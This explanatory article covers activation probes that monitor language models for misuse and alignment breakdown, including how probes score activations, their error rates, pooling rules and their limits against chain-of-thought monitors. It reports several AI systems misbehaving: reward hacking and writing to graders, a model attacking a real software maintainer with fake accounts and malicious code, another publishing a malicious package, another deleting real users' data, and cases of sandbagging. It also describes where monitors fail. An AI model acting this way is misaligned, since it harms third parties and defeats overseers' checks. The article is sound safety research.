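# Monitoring a language model's activations during use to detect and locate alignment breakdown

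## What it means to monitor a model's activations

Activation monitoring is a way of supervising a language model while people are using it. To produce each word, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations. An activation monitor computes a warning score from these numbers. If the score passes a threshold set by the operator, the system might stop the answer or pass the case to a slower, more careful check.

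Developers want such monitors because training does not fully determine how a model will behave. Misuse occurs when a user tries to get harmful help, for instance with breaking into a company's network. An alignment breakdown occurs when the model acts against the intentions its developers trained it to follow, for instance by faking a test result during an ordinary coding task. Developers can use the same methods to monitor for both, but much of the strongest evidence concerns misuse, and a monitor that detects harmful requests may not detect misconduct by the model itself.

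### From text to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, so "monitoring" might become "monitor" and "ing". It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer does a calculation on the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token has its own.

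Each layer can also copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current token, so the vector at "it" can carry information about whatever "it" refers to. By the middle layers, a single token's vector can reflect much of the text before it. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

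"Activations" covers all the intermediate numbers in this process, including those inside the layers, but most monitors read the residual stream at one layer or a few. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these vectors hold rich information about what the model is computing, but people can't interpret the raw numbers. A monitor therefore needs a rule for turning several thousand numbers into a single number.

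### The linear probe

The commonest rule is a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples of activations. The simplest kind is the linear probe:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector for one token at one layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Adding the bias b, a single number, gives the logit. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5.

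Suppose the vector had only three entries, h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), with weights w = (1, −0.5, 2) and bias b = −3. The entry-by-entry products are 0.8, 0.1 and 3.0, which add up to 3.9. Adding the bias gives a logit of 0.9, and σ(0.9) is about 0.71. If only the third entry of h changed, falling from 1.5 to 1.0, the logit would drop to −0.1 and the score to about 0.48. The third entry affects the score most because its weight is the largest. A real probe has thousands of weights, so it is usually more helpful to think of w as a direction in activation space. The further h extends in that direction, the higher the score.

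The weights are learned from labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the language model, saved the vectors from a layer near the middle, and adjusted the probe's parameters to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the scores move away from the labels. Each token in a prompt yields its own vector. The simplest way to combine them, and one of their baselines, is to average w·h over all the tokens; more elaborate designs weight some tokens more heavily.

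A monitor's score measures how closely the current activations resemble those of the examples labelled "bad" rather than those labelled "harmless". A score of 0.71 therefore does not mean there is a 71% chance that the model is misbehaving. The score can differ greatly from the actual probability if the examples were unrepresentative, or if misbehaviour is far rarer in use than in the training set.

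### Thresholds and errors

To turn a score into an alarm, the operator picks a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the first vector above would set off the alarm and the second would not. The choice of threshold depends on which errors the operator can tolerate, and two rates describe those errors.

A monitor might be tested on 1,000 harmless cases and 20 real breakdowns. If, at a threshold of 0.7, it raises an alarm on 10 of the harmless cases and 15 of the breakdowns, its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm) is 10/1,000, or 1%. Its recall, also called the true-positive rate (the share of real breakdowns that set off an alarm), is 15/20, or 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch three more breakdowns but add 40 false alarms, raising recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 5%. With a fixed probe, moving the threshold to improve one rate risks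 worsening the other. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a service that handles a million harmless requests.

Researchers often compare probes using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

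A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every bad case at the low false-positive rates that live systems need. For example, a monitor might score five of 100 harmless cases at 0.95 and the rest below 0.5, and score all ten bad cases at 0.8. Each bad case outscores 95 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases has to set the threshold at 0.95 or above, and the monitor then catches none of the bad cases. Experiments that report only AUROC therefore don't show how well a monitor would work at low false-positive rates.

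### How activation monitors differ from text monitors

The alternative is a text monitor, a second model or classifier that reads only the monitored model's inputs and outputs. If the monitored model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts, a text monitor can read this chain of thought too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read the chain of thought of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, during coding tasks. It looked for reward hacking, which means getting the training reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. They found that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone, and that the monitor did not have to be the stronger model.

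The two kinds of monitor differ most in cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a second model of similar size could double the cost. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. A linear probe on a vector of 5,000 numbers adds about 5,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself performs billions. On Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack prompts, the best probes came close to the accuracy of classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They tested the probes only on users' prompts, not on the model's own conduct.

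Probes and text monitors also differ in timing. The model computes a token's vector before it chooses the next token, so a probe can score the whole prompt before the answer begins and continue scoring as the model writes. A text monitor must process the full text itself. It can run alongside the main model, but the user gets the answer later if the system holds it until the monitor finishes.

Monitoring activations requires more access than monitoring text, because only someone who runs the model can read its activations. That could be the developer, a hosting company that holds the model's weights, or anyone if the weights are public. A business that rents a closed model over the internet receives only text, so it can build only a text monitor. Even that text can be incomplete, because some developers withhold the raw chain of thought and supply a summary instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra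 System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of these summaries were missing when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on long simulated cyberattacks.

Text monitors have other advantages. A text monitor can explain its verdict in words, and a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting its instructions, whereas a probe returns only a number and needs new labelled examples for each new target. Language models also handle unfamiliar input better. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and they got their lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model.

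### From diagnostic tool to safety monitor

Probes began as a way of studying neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed using them to find out what each intermediate layer contributes. They found that linear separability, meaning how well a flat boundary can divide one class of input from another, rose steadily from layer to layer. They also used probes for debugging, to detect certain faults that the network's overall error rate did not make apparent. Later monitors rely on the same idea, that a fault can be detected inside a network even when it doesn't show in the network's results.

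Researchers applied the method to language models largely unchanged. *LPASS* (2025), a paper about finding security flaws in software, describes the usual setup, in which a classifier after each layer predicts some simple property from the activations, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. Comparing the results across layers indicates where the model holds that information. In this setup, researchers use probes in the laboratory, on inputs whose answers they already know.

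Researchers turned towards supervising models in use around 2023 and 2024. The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* compared simple probes with strong text classifiers at catching harmful output from deployed models, and found the probes competitive in accuracy, at low false-positive rates and on new kinds of input. The errors of the two methods were uncorrelated, so combining them could catch cases that either would miss alone. The paper also found probes harder to fool than text classifiers, but that result has not fully held in deployment. Kramár and colleagues, whose work fed into live monitors on Gemini, say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

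### Why interest rose in 2026

For a while, monitoring a model's chain of thought looked more promising than monitoring its activations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations called it a unique opportunity for safety, but acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI made it the company's main bet. The rationale, according to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), was that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if developers reward only the outcome and never the reasoning itself.

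Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, now writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised, as OpenAI was trying to do. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing any of it down.

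OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, support this. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which OpenAI published the previous December, presented a suite of 13 tests. In tests of this kind, a second model tries to work out from the chain of thought what the first one did. At most lengths of reasoning, the second model could infer less from Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the drop came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more. In a few tests, length did not explain the drop. On one set of health questions, a change the testers made to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change. However, monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with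 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics without written reasoning. The length of problem that Astra solved half the time was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems had leaked into the training data, but even a much smaller jump would matter to anyone who relies on reading the reasoning. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising how.

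Activations are attractive to monitor now because computation that leaves no trace in the text still has to pass through them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought, and Pachocki sees great value in combining chain-of-thought and activation monitoring. By October, activation probes formed the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This does not establish that a probe can find what the text leaves out. A vector can contain information that no simple rule can extract, and a rule that works in the laboratory may fail on live traffic.

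Anyone who wants to rely on an activation monitor has four questions to answer:

1. What should it detect? "Acting against the developers' intentions" is too vague to label examples with, and different failures may look quite different inside the network.
2. How should its builders construct it? They have to choose which activations to read, which examples to learn from, and how to combine the scores of thousands of tokens.
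3. Where did the failure happen? An alarm on a task that ran for hours is of limited use until someone can find the step that went wrong, or the part of the network that produced it.
4. How would anyone know that it works? Test cases are mostly ones that researchers wrote or provoked, and a model in real use may fail in ways that resemble none of them.

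## What counts as alignment breakdown

An alignment breakdown is a single episode in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes keeping to the limits people have set for it. A model might act as intended on a thousand tasks and fail to on the next, and a monitor that runs during use has to detect that one failure.

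Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when three of them failed. If the user asked for a false report to show a client, this is misuse. If the agent misread the log, it is an honest mistake. If the agent read the failures correctly and reported a pass anyway so that it could finish, it is an alignment breakdown. The report could be identical in all three cases. If the agent can't fix the code and says so, it shows only a lack of ability.

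Misuse and breakdown can also happen together. When a user asks for help with a weapon and a model trained to refuse helps anyway, the request is misuse and the model's compliance is a breakdown.

Operators usually want to catch more than breakdowns. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In a companion report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The primer includes mistakes among the things to detect, alongside unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Mistakes are worth catching, but a probe trained with mistakes and breakdowns under one label may learn only what they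 share, perhaps just that a task is going badly.

### The main kinds of breakdown

Reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Someone reading a single answer could easily have mistaken the disclaimers for candour.

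Deception has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which is systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. A likely case occurred in UK AISI's testing in July 2026, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created several fake accounts to press that person into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. The institute's first statement, quoted by The Record, referred only to "potentially deceptive behaviors". This caution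 was reasonable because Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas".

Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, for instance to make a dangerous ability look weaker in a test. Smith and colleagues describe a case close to this, in which a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single-letter reply. Gemma often picked a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this. Smith and colleagues think the wrong answers more likely came from a conflict between refusing and following the required format, though they allow that Gemma may have tried to deceive and failed to suppress the disclaimer.

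Harmful compliance is giving dangerous help that the model should have refused. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking, to see what careless training would produce. In simulations, the model tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons. This was therefore also reward hacking, and many real cases will fit more than one heading.

The last kind is reckless pursuit of a task. In one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve a secret from a simulated company. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number to open one, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package.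 One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model pursued no goal other than the exercise it had been given.

There are finer divisions, including a taxonomy of 18 indicators of misalignment, but even a precise list of failures does not specify what a monitor should predict about each one.

### Four things a monitor might predict

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes four monitoring targets: a property of the input, a future behaviour, a property of the completed output, and a causal state, meaning something inside the model that produces the behaviour. The same episode can have different labels depending on the target.

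In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. After about 1,800 actions against the permitted target, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users, read their data and deleted an account.

| Target | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Input property | Does the prompt ask for a cyberattack? | Yes, from the first action |
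| Future behaviour | On finding the real company, will the model act against it? | Yes in the incident; in about 69% of reruns |
| Completed output | Does the record contain an unauthorised intrusion? | Yes, but only after the model found the real company |
| Causal internal state | Was the model knowingly exceeding its permission? | Probably not |

The input label doesn't help find the breakdown, because the prompt calls for an attack throughout and the testers wanted the early attacks. The label for future behaviour depends on which actions the labeller counts as breakdown. In 48% of reruns, the model only read pages or user data on the real site. In another 21%, it changed data, scanned the site or tried to get round its login.

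The evidence about the model's internal state comes from reruns in which Anthropic edited what the model saw. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, Opus 4.7 still acted against the company in about 67% of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had already called the target real, so the results suggest that it went ahead because it assumed it had permission. They don't identify which activations carry this assumption. Identifying them would require changing the activations directly and checking whether the behaviour changed.

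Gao warns against renaming the target after the experiment. One of the probes in Gao's audit predicts whether an input describes a high-stakes situation, and another predicts whether the model is about to refuse. Good results on the first show that the activations carry information about stakes, but not that they predict whether the model will misbehave. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which concerns monitors that read the chain of thought, uses a different division, sorting its tests into intervention, process and outcome-property. Builders need to choose the target before they label any data, whichever scheme they use.

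### Hard cases

**A model that argues itself into breakdown.** In all four incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the prompts listed which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic first reported that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise, which would make the incidents honest mistakes caused by the testers. In September, the company withdrew this interpretation for Mythos 5 and conceded that it had inferred too much about the model's beliefs from the model's statements.

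An honest mistake should disappear as the evidence improves. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion at only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then reran the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was told unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of reruns.

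Järviniemi and colleagues got a starker result from the UK AISI case. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 reads when it resumes a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the software maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model would usually acknowledge, if asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. These were simulated continuations of a single incident, but the attacks are hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding.

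By this test, Mythos 5's conduct was a breakdown, even though the testers' errors contributed to it. Opus 4.7's case is less clear. It responded to evidence that it lacked permission, as a mistaken but well-meaning agent would, but it raised the question of permission by itself in only 1.5% of reruns. Being that careless with other people's data is probably also a breakdown, though a milder one.

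A deception probe should give a low score to a model that has sincerely convinced itself that its act is allowed. The model is saying something false, but it isn't trying to mislead anyone about what it believes. The low score would be accurate as a measure of deception, but an operator who took it to mean that nothing was wrong would be badly mistaken. If the model still has doubts and is hiding them, the score should be high.

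Anthropic could not establish which of these was true of Mythos 5. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translations indicated that the surroundings were real. But such translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

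The answer may also have changed during the run. Shortly after Mythos 5 chose the PyPI plan, it acknowledged about 88% of the time, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Its answers varied with the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence about its beliefs. If they do reflect something internal, a deception probe would have been most likely to work more than a thousand actions before the harm. Anthropic found that its new chain-of-thought monitors would also have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning would have led them to treat the environment as simulated. An operator worried about self-persuasion therefore needs a monitor that looks for something other than deception, such as unauthorised action or lopsided treatment of evidence.

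A novelist might ask a model to write dialogue for a guard who hides a security breach from the president. The guard's lines are false, but the model has done what the user wanted and nobody is misled, so this is not alignment breakdown. A probe trained to detect false statements might still flag the lines.

This matters because researchers often use such scenes as examples of deception. In a prompt from MASK, a test of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent in this position. When Smith and colleagues gave the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model reassured the president that all was secure and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. When they asked Gemini who had likely written such prompts, its most common guesses included AI safety researchers.

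**Innocent steps.** When asked why it was going ahead, Mythos 5 replied that its current step, registering a throwaway account, was not the harmful act. That is true of the step taken alone, since people open such accounts every day. UK AISI later built 100 simulated scenarios in which an attack on a third party passes through up to five stages. The first stage, investigating the third party, has no effects outside the exercise, and every model tested often reached it. Mythos 5 went on to try to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 1%.

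If each action is labeled separately, the early ones are labeled harmless and a monitor learns to ignore them. Giving every action the label of the whole run instead teaches the monitor that looking at a public repository is a sign of attack. It would be better to label the plan, starting from the point where the model commits to it. Someone would then have to find that point and, in Opus 5's case, decide whether there was a plan at all.

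### The labelling problem for deception

Several of these cases turn on what the model believed. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, make this the centre of an argument about deception detectors, which has roughly this form:

1. To show that a deception detector works, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive and others that they know to be honest.
2. An example is strategic deception only if the model is trying to cause a false belief for some purpose, so labelling it requires knowing what the model believes and intends.
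3. Researchers can't yet establish a language model's beliefs and intentions with confidence.
4. They therefore lack the examples they would need to show that a deception detector works.

The second premise excludes much that looks like deception. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no thought of what its owner believes. The detector is meant for deception like a poker player's bluff, which is chosen for its effect on an opponent's mind. Smith and colleagues apply the distinction to a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries would look the same whether the model was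 planning to evade the monitor or had picked up a reflex.

For the third premise, they add that a prompt can change what a model believes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini gives its real name elsewhere might therefore be mislabelling a sincere statement.

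One reply is to detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to provoke, and a detector for them would cover most cases of serious deception. It would miss a model that misled people with carefully chosen true statements. It would also still depend on knowing what the model believes, and it would not resolve the puzzle about fiction.

A second reply is to take the labels from the chain of thought, counting a model as deceptive when it writes that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this for the models of 2025, but point out that it labels every unspoken deception as honest. A detector that had only learned to recognise talk of deceiving would then get a perfect score. The method is also less safe for newer models, since GPT-6 Astra can solve much longer problems than its predecessor without writing out its reasoning.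 Mythos 5's written reasoning mostly described a simulation, so labels taken from it would have marked the run as honest.

Researchers can also train a model to deceive, so that they know what behavior it was trained to produce, but they know less about what the model learned from that training. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything false.

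Researchers can instead collect cases of deception that arise without prompting. The incidents of 2026 provide far more of these than Smith and colleagues had, and the investigations that followed used the method they recommend, which is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes. Two teams with access to the full reasoning established a great deal about what Mythos 5 would do, but neither could be sure what it believed.

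A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, since machine learning models often generalise in this way. But checking this would require known examples of strategic deception, which is the same requirement as in the first premise.

The argument does not apply to every activation monitor. Labelling an unauthorised intrusion requires only a log and a list of permitted systems, not a theory of the model's mind. In the Mythos 5 case, these would have been enough to label the publication of the package as a breakdown. However, a monitor trained on such labels may learn only what intrusions look like, and may give no warning of an intention the model hasn't yet acted on. It also covers only the failures someone thought to label.

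The argument's threat to deception probes depends on how strongly one reads the third premise. Smith and colleagues say that attributing beliefs and goals is difficult at best and, at worst, possibly underdetermined, meaning that no evidence would settle it. If it is only difficult, a few dozen carefully investigated cases might be enough to test a probe, though too few to train one. Mythos 5's contradictory answers are at least compatible with its having had no settled belief about whether its targets were real. If it had none, neither "deceptive" nor "honest" would have been a correct label for what it wrote.

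## How a probe turns activations into a running score

The operator of a monitor wants a single score that stays up to date as a session goes on. A coding agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, each with a vector at every layer. Most recent probes reduce these vectors to a score in three steps: a feature map prepares each token's activations, a rule combines the results across tokens, and a final formula converts the combination into a score between 0 and 1.

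Most of these designs come from work on misuse, so their results are only indirect evidence about catching a model's own misconduct.

### The feature map

The simplest feature map passes on the raw residual-stream vector from one layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which they picked by checking an early probe on held-out examples. Kramár and colleagues also read a single layer, from the middle of Gemini, but put each vector through a small neural network first. With two sets of weights, such a network computes

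xₜ = A₁·ReLU(A₂·hₜ)

Here hₜ is the activation vector at token t, A₁ and A₂ are grids of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra step lets the probe respond to combinations, so it can require signs of both exploit code and a real target, whereas in a linear probe a very strong sign of exploit code can make up for the absence of any sign of a real target.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the probe linear but expanded its input by joining the vectors from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 end to end. They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attackers' success rate was about 1.4% with all layers and higher with every probe that used fewer.

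Reading every layer still takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues did not try all-layer probes, so it is unclear whether combining more layers with a more complex feature map would also combine their benefits.

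### Combining evidence across tokens

Most probe designs pool scores across tokens because single-token scores are noisy. A probe could instead raise an alarm whenever a single token's score passes the threshold, since each token's vector already carries some context. In the formulas below, xₜ is the output of the feature map at token t, and zₜ = w·xₜ + b is that token's logit.

The running mean gives every token the same weight:

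mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (zₜ − mₜ₋₁)/t

The system stores only the current mean and the number of tokens so far. Every token stays in the mean, but its share shrinks as the text grows, and the order of the tokens makes no difference.

An exponential moving average favours recent tokens:

eₜ = α·zₜ + (1 − α)·eₜ₋₁

With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used, a token's weight halves each time a new one arrives. After ten more tokens, its weight is below 0.05%, so the average reflects only the last few tokens. The system can keep the highest value the average has reached so that a warning isn't lost. A plain average over a sliding window of ten tokens also reflects only recent text, but each token keeps its full weight until it leaves the window.

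Attention pooling weights tokens by a learned measure of importance. It uses two learned lists of weights, q and v, and two running totals:

Nₜ = Nₜ₋₁ + exp(q·xₜ)·(v·xₜ)

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ + exp(q·xₜ)

The pooled value is Nₜ/Dₜ. The product v·xₜ measures how bad the token looks, and exp(q·xₜ) determines how much it counts. Because the totals carry forward, the system never has to reprocess earlier text. An important token from early in a conversation keeps its large weight, so attention pooling can retain its influence for much longer than a moving average can. But attention pooling can't retain the order of events, and because Dₜ only grows, enough unimportant tokens will eventually outweigh an important one.

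The probe can also learn to weight the wrong words. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, it scored "jammer" as high-stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the prompt as low-stakes.

A recurrent probe keeps a list of numbers, its state, and revises it at every token:

sₜ = (1 − gₜ) ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + gₜ ⊙ cₜ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The probe computes the gate, gₜ = σ(G·xₜ), and the new content, cₜ = C·xₜ, from the current token. Each entry of the state keeps its old value if its gate is near 0 and is replaced by the new content if its gate is near 1. In principle, the state could retain an instruction not to touch the production database until the agent writes a command to delete it, 50,000 tokens later. The Iris Cyber Probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues,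 2026) uses a state of this kind with 128 entries. The drawback is that the state has a fixed size, and the probe must learn from examples what to keep.

The last part applies the linear probe's formula to the pooled evidence, without the weights if pooling has already produced a single number.

The pooling rule can greatly change a text's score. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which ten consecutive ones score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. Real probes usually pool logits, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with scores. The mean is (10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0.1)/1,000, or 0.108, barely above the background score of 0.1. The maximum and the mean of the best ten-token window are both 0.9. If only one token scores 0.9, the maximum is still 0.9, but the best window's mean falls to 0.18.

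The table adds the other rules and a case where the same ten-token burst occurs in a million tokens. In the attention row, each suspicious token has e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Rule | Ten-token burst in 1,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 | Ten-token burst in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best ten-token window | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
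| Highest moving average (α = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The maximum looks safe in the last column only because the example has no stray tokens there. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored 0.9 by chance, such a token would appear in about 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts and in almost every harmless million-token text. Windows have a milder form of the same weakness, since a longer text has more chances for ten suspicious tokens to occur close together.

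### When the evidence is spread through the text

The best pooling rule depends on the property being detected, because some properties are spread over a whole text and others lie in a few words. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes interactions, such as those involving medical advice, where the model's answer could have serious consequences whether or not anyone is misbehaving.

The researchers had GPT-4o write training examples, then removed ambiguous ones and those whose label could be guessed from a single word, such as "minor". They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including doctors' notes, mental health posts and records of tool use. GPT-4o also labeled the test data. A post about the study, *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, reports that people agreed with those labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6%.

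McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules. The rule that used only the last token consistently did badly. The mean, attention pooling and a softmax rule, which gives higher-scoring tokens more weight, did best, with similar results. The researchers suggest this is because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. The rules based on a maximum did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words were enough to indicate the stakes.

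The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the test sets. They performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters acting as text monitors, using roughly a millionth of the compute. The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases when false alarms were limited to 1% of low-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

Some of the probe's errors suggest that it was partly responding to vocabulary. It flagged a question about whether it was wrong to carry a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". It missed a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering". It could also miss a request for instructions on harassing people when that request followed one for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. This last error is a small example of dilution, which becomes the main problem in longer prompts.

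### A few harmful lines in a million tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several large code repositories. An attacker can put a short request for a cyberattack anywhere among them. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, made by adding open-source code to harmful and harmless requests. They placed the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

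The mean probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones. Attention pooling's miss rate rose from 10.0% to 87.9%. Both failed in the way the last column of the example suggests.

Taking a maximum instead solved this problem and created another. One of their designs, MultiMax, has several heads, each with its own list of weights v. It takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

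score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·xⱼ)

When they applied this rule to a probe trained with attention pooling, it missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

McKenzie and colleagues had already tried taking the highest mean score over all windows of a fixed length. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that keeps the maximum over windows but replaces the plain mean in each ten-token window with an attention-weighted one. A harmful passage is then averaged only with nearby tokens, however long the prompt is, and a stray token has less effect unless it gets most of the weight in its window.

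| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
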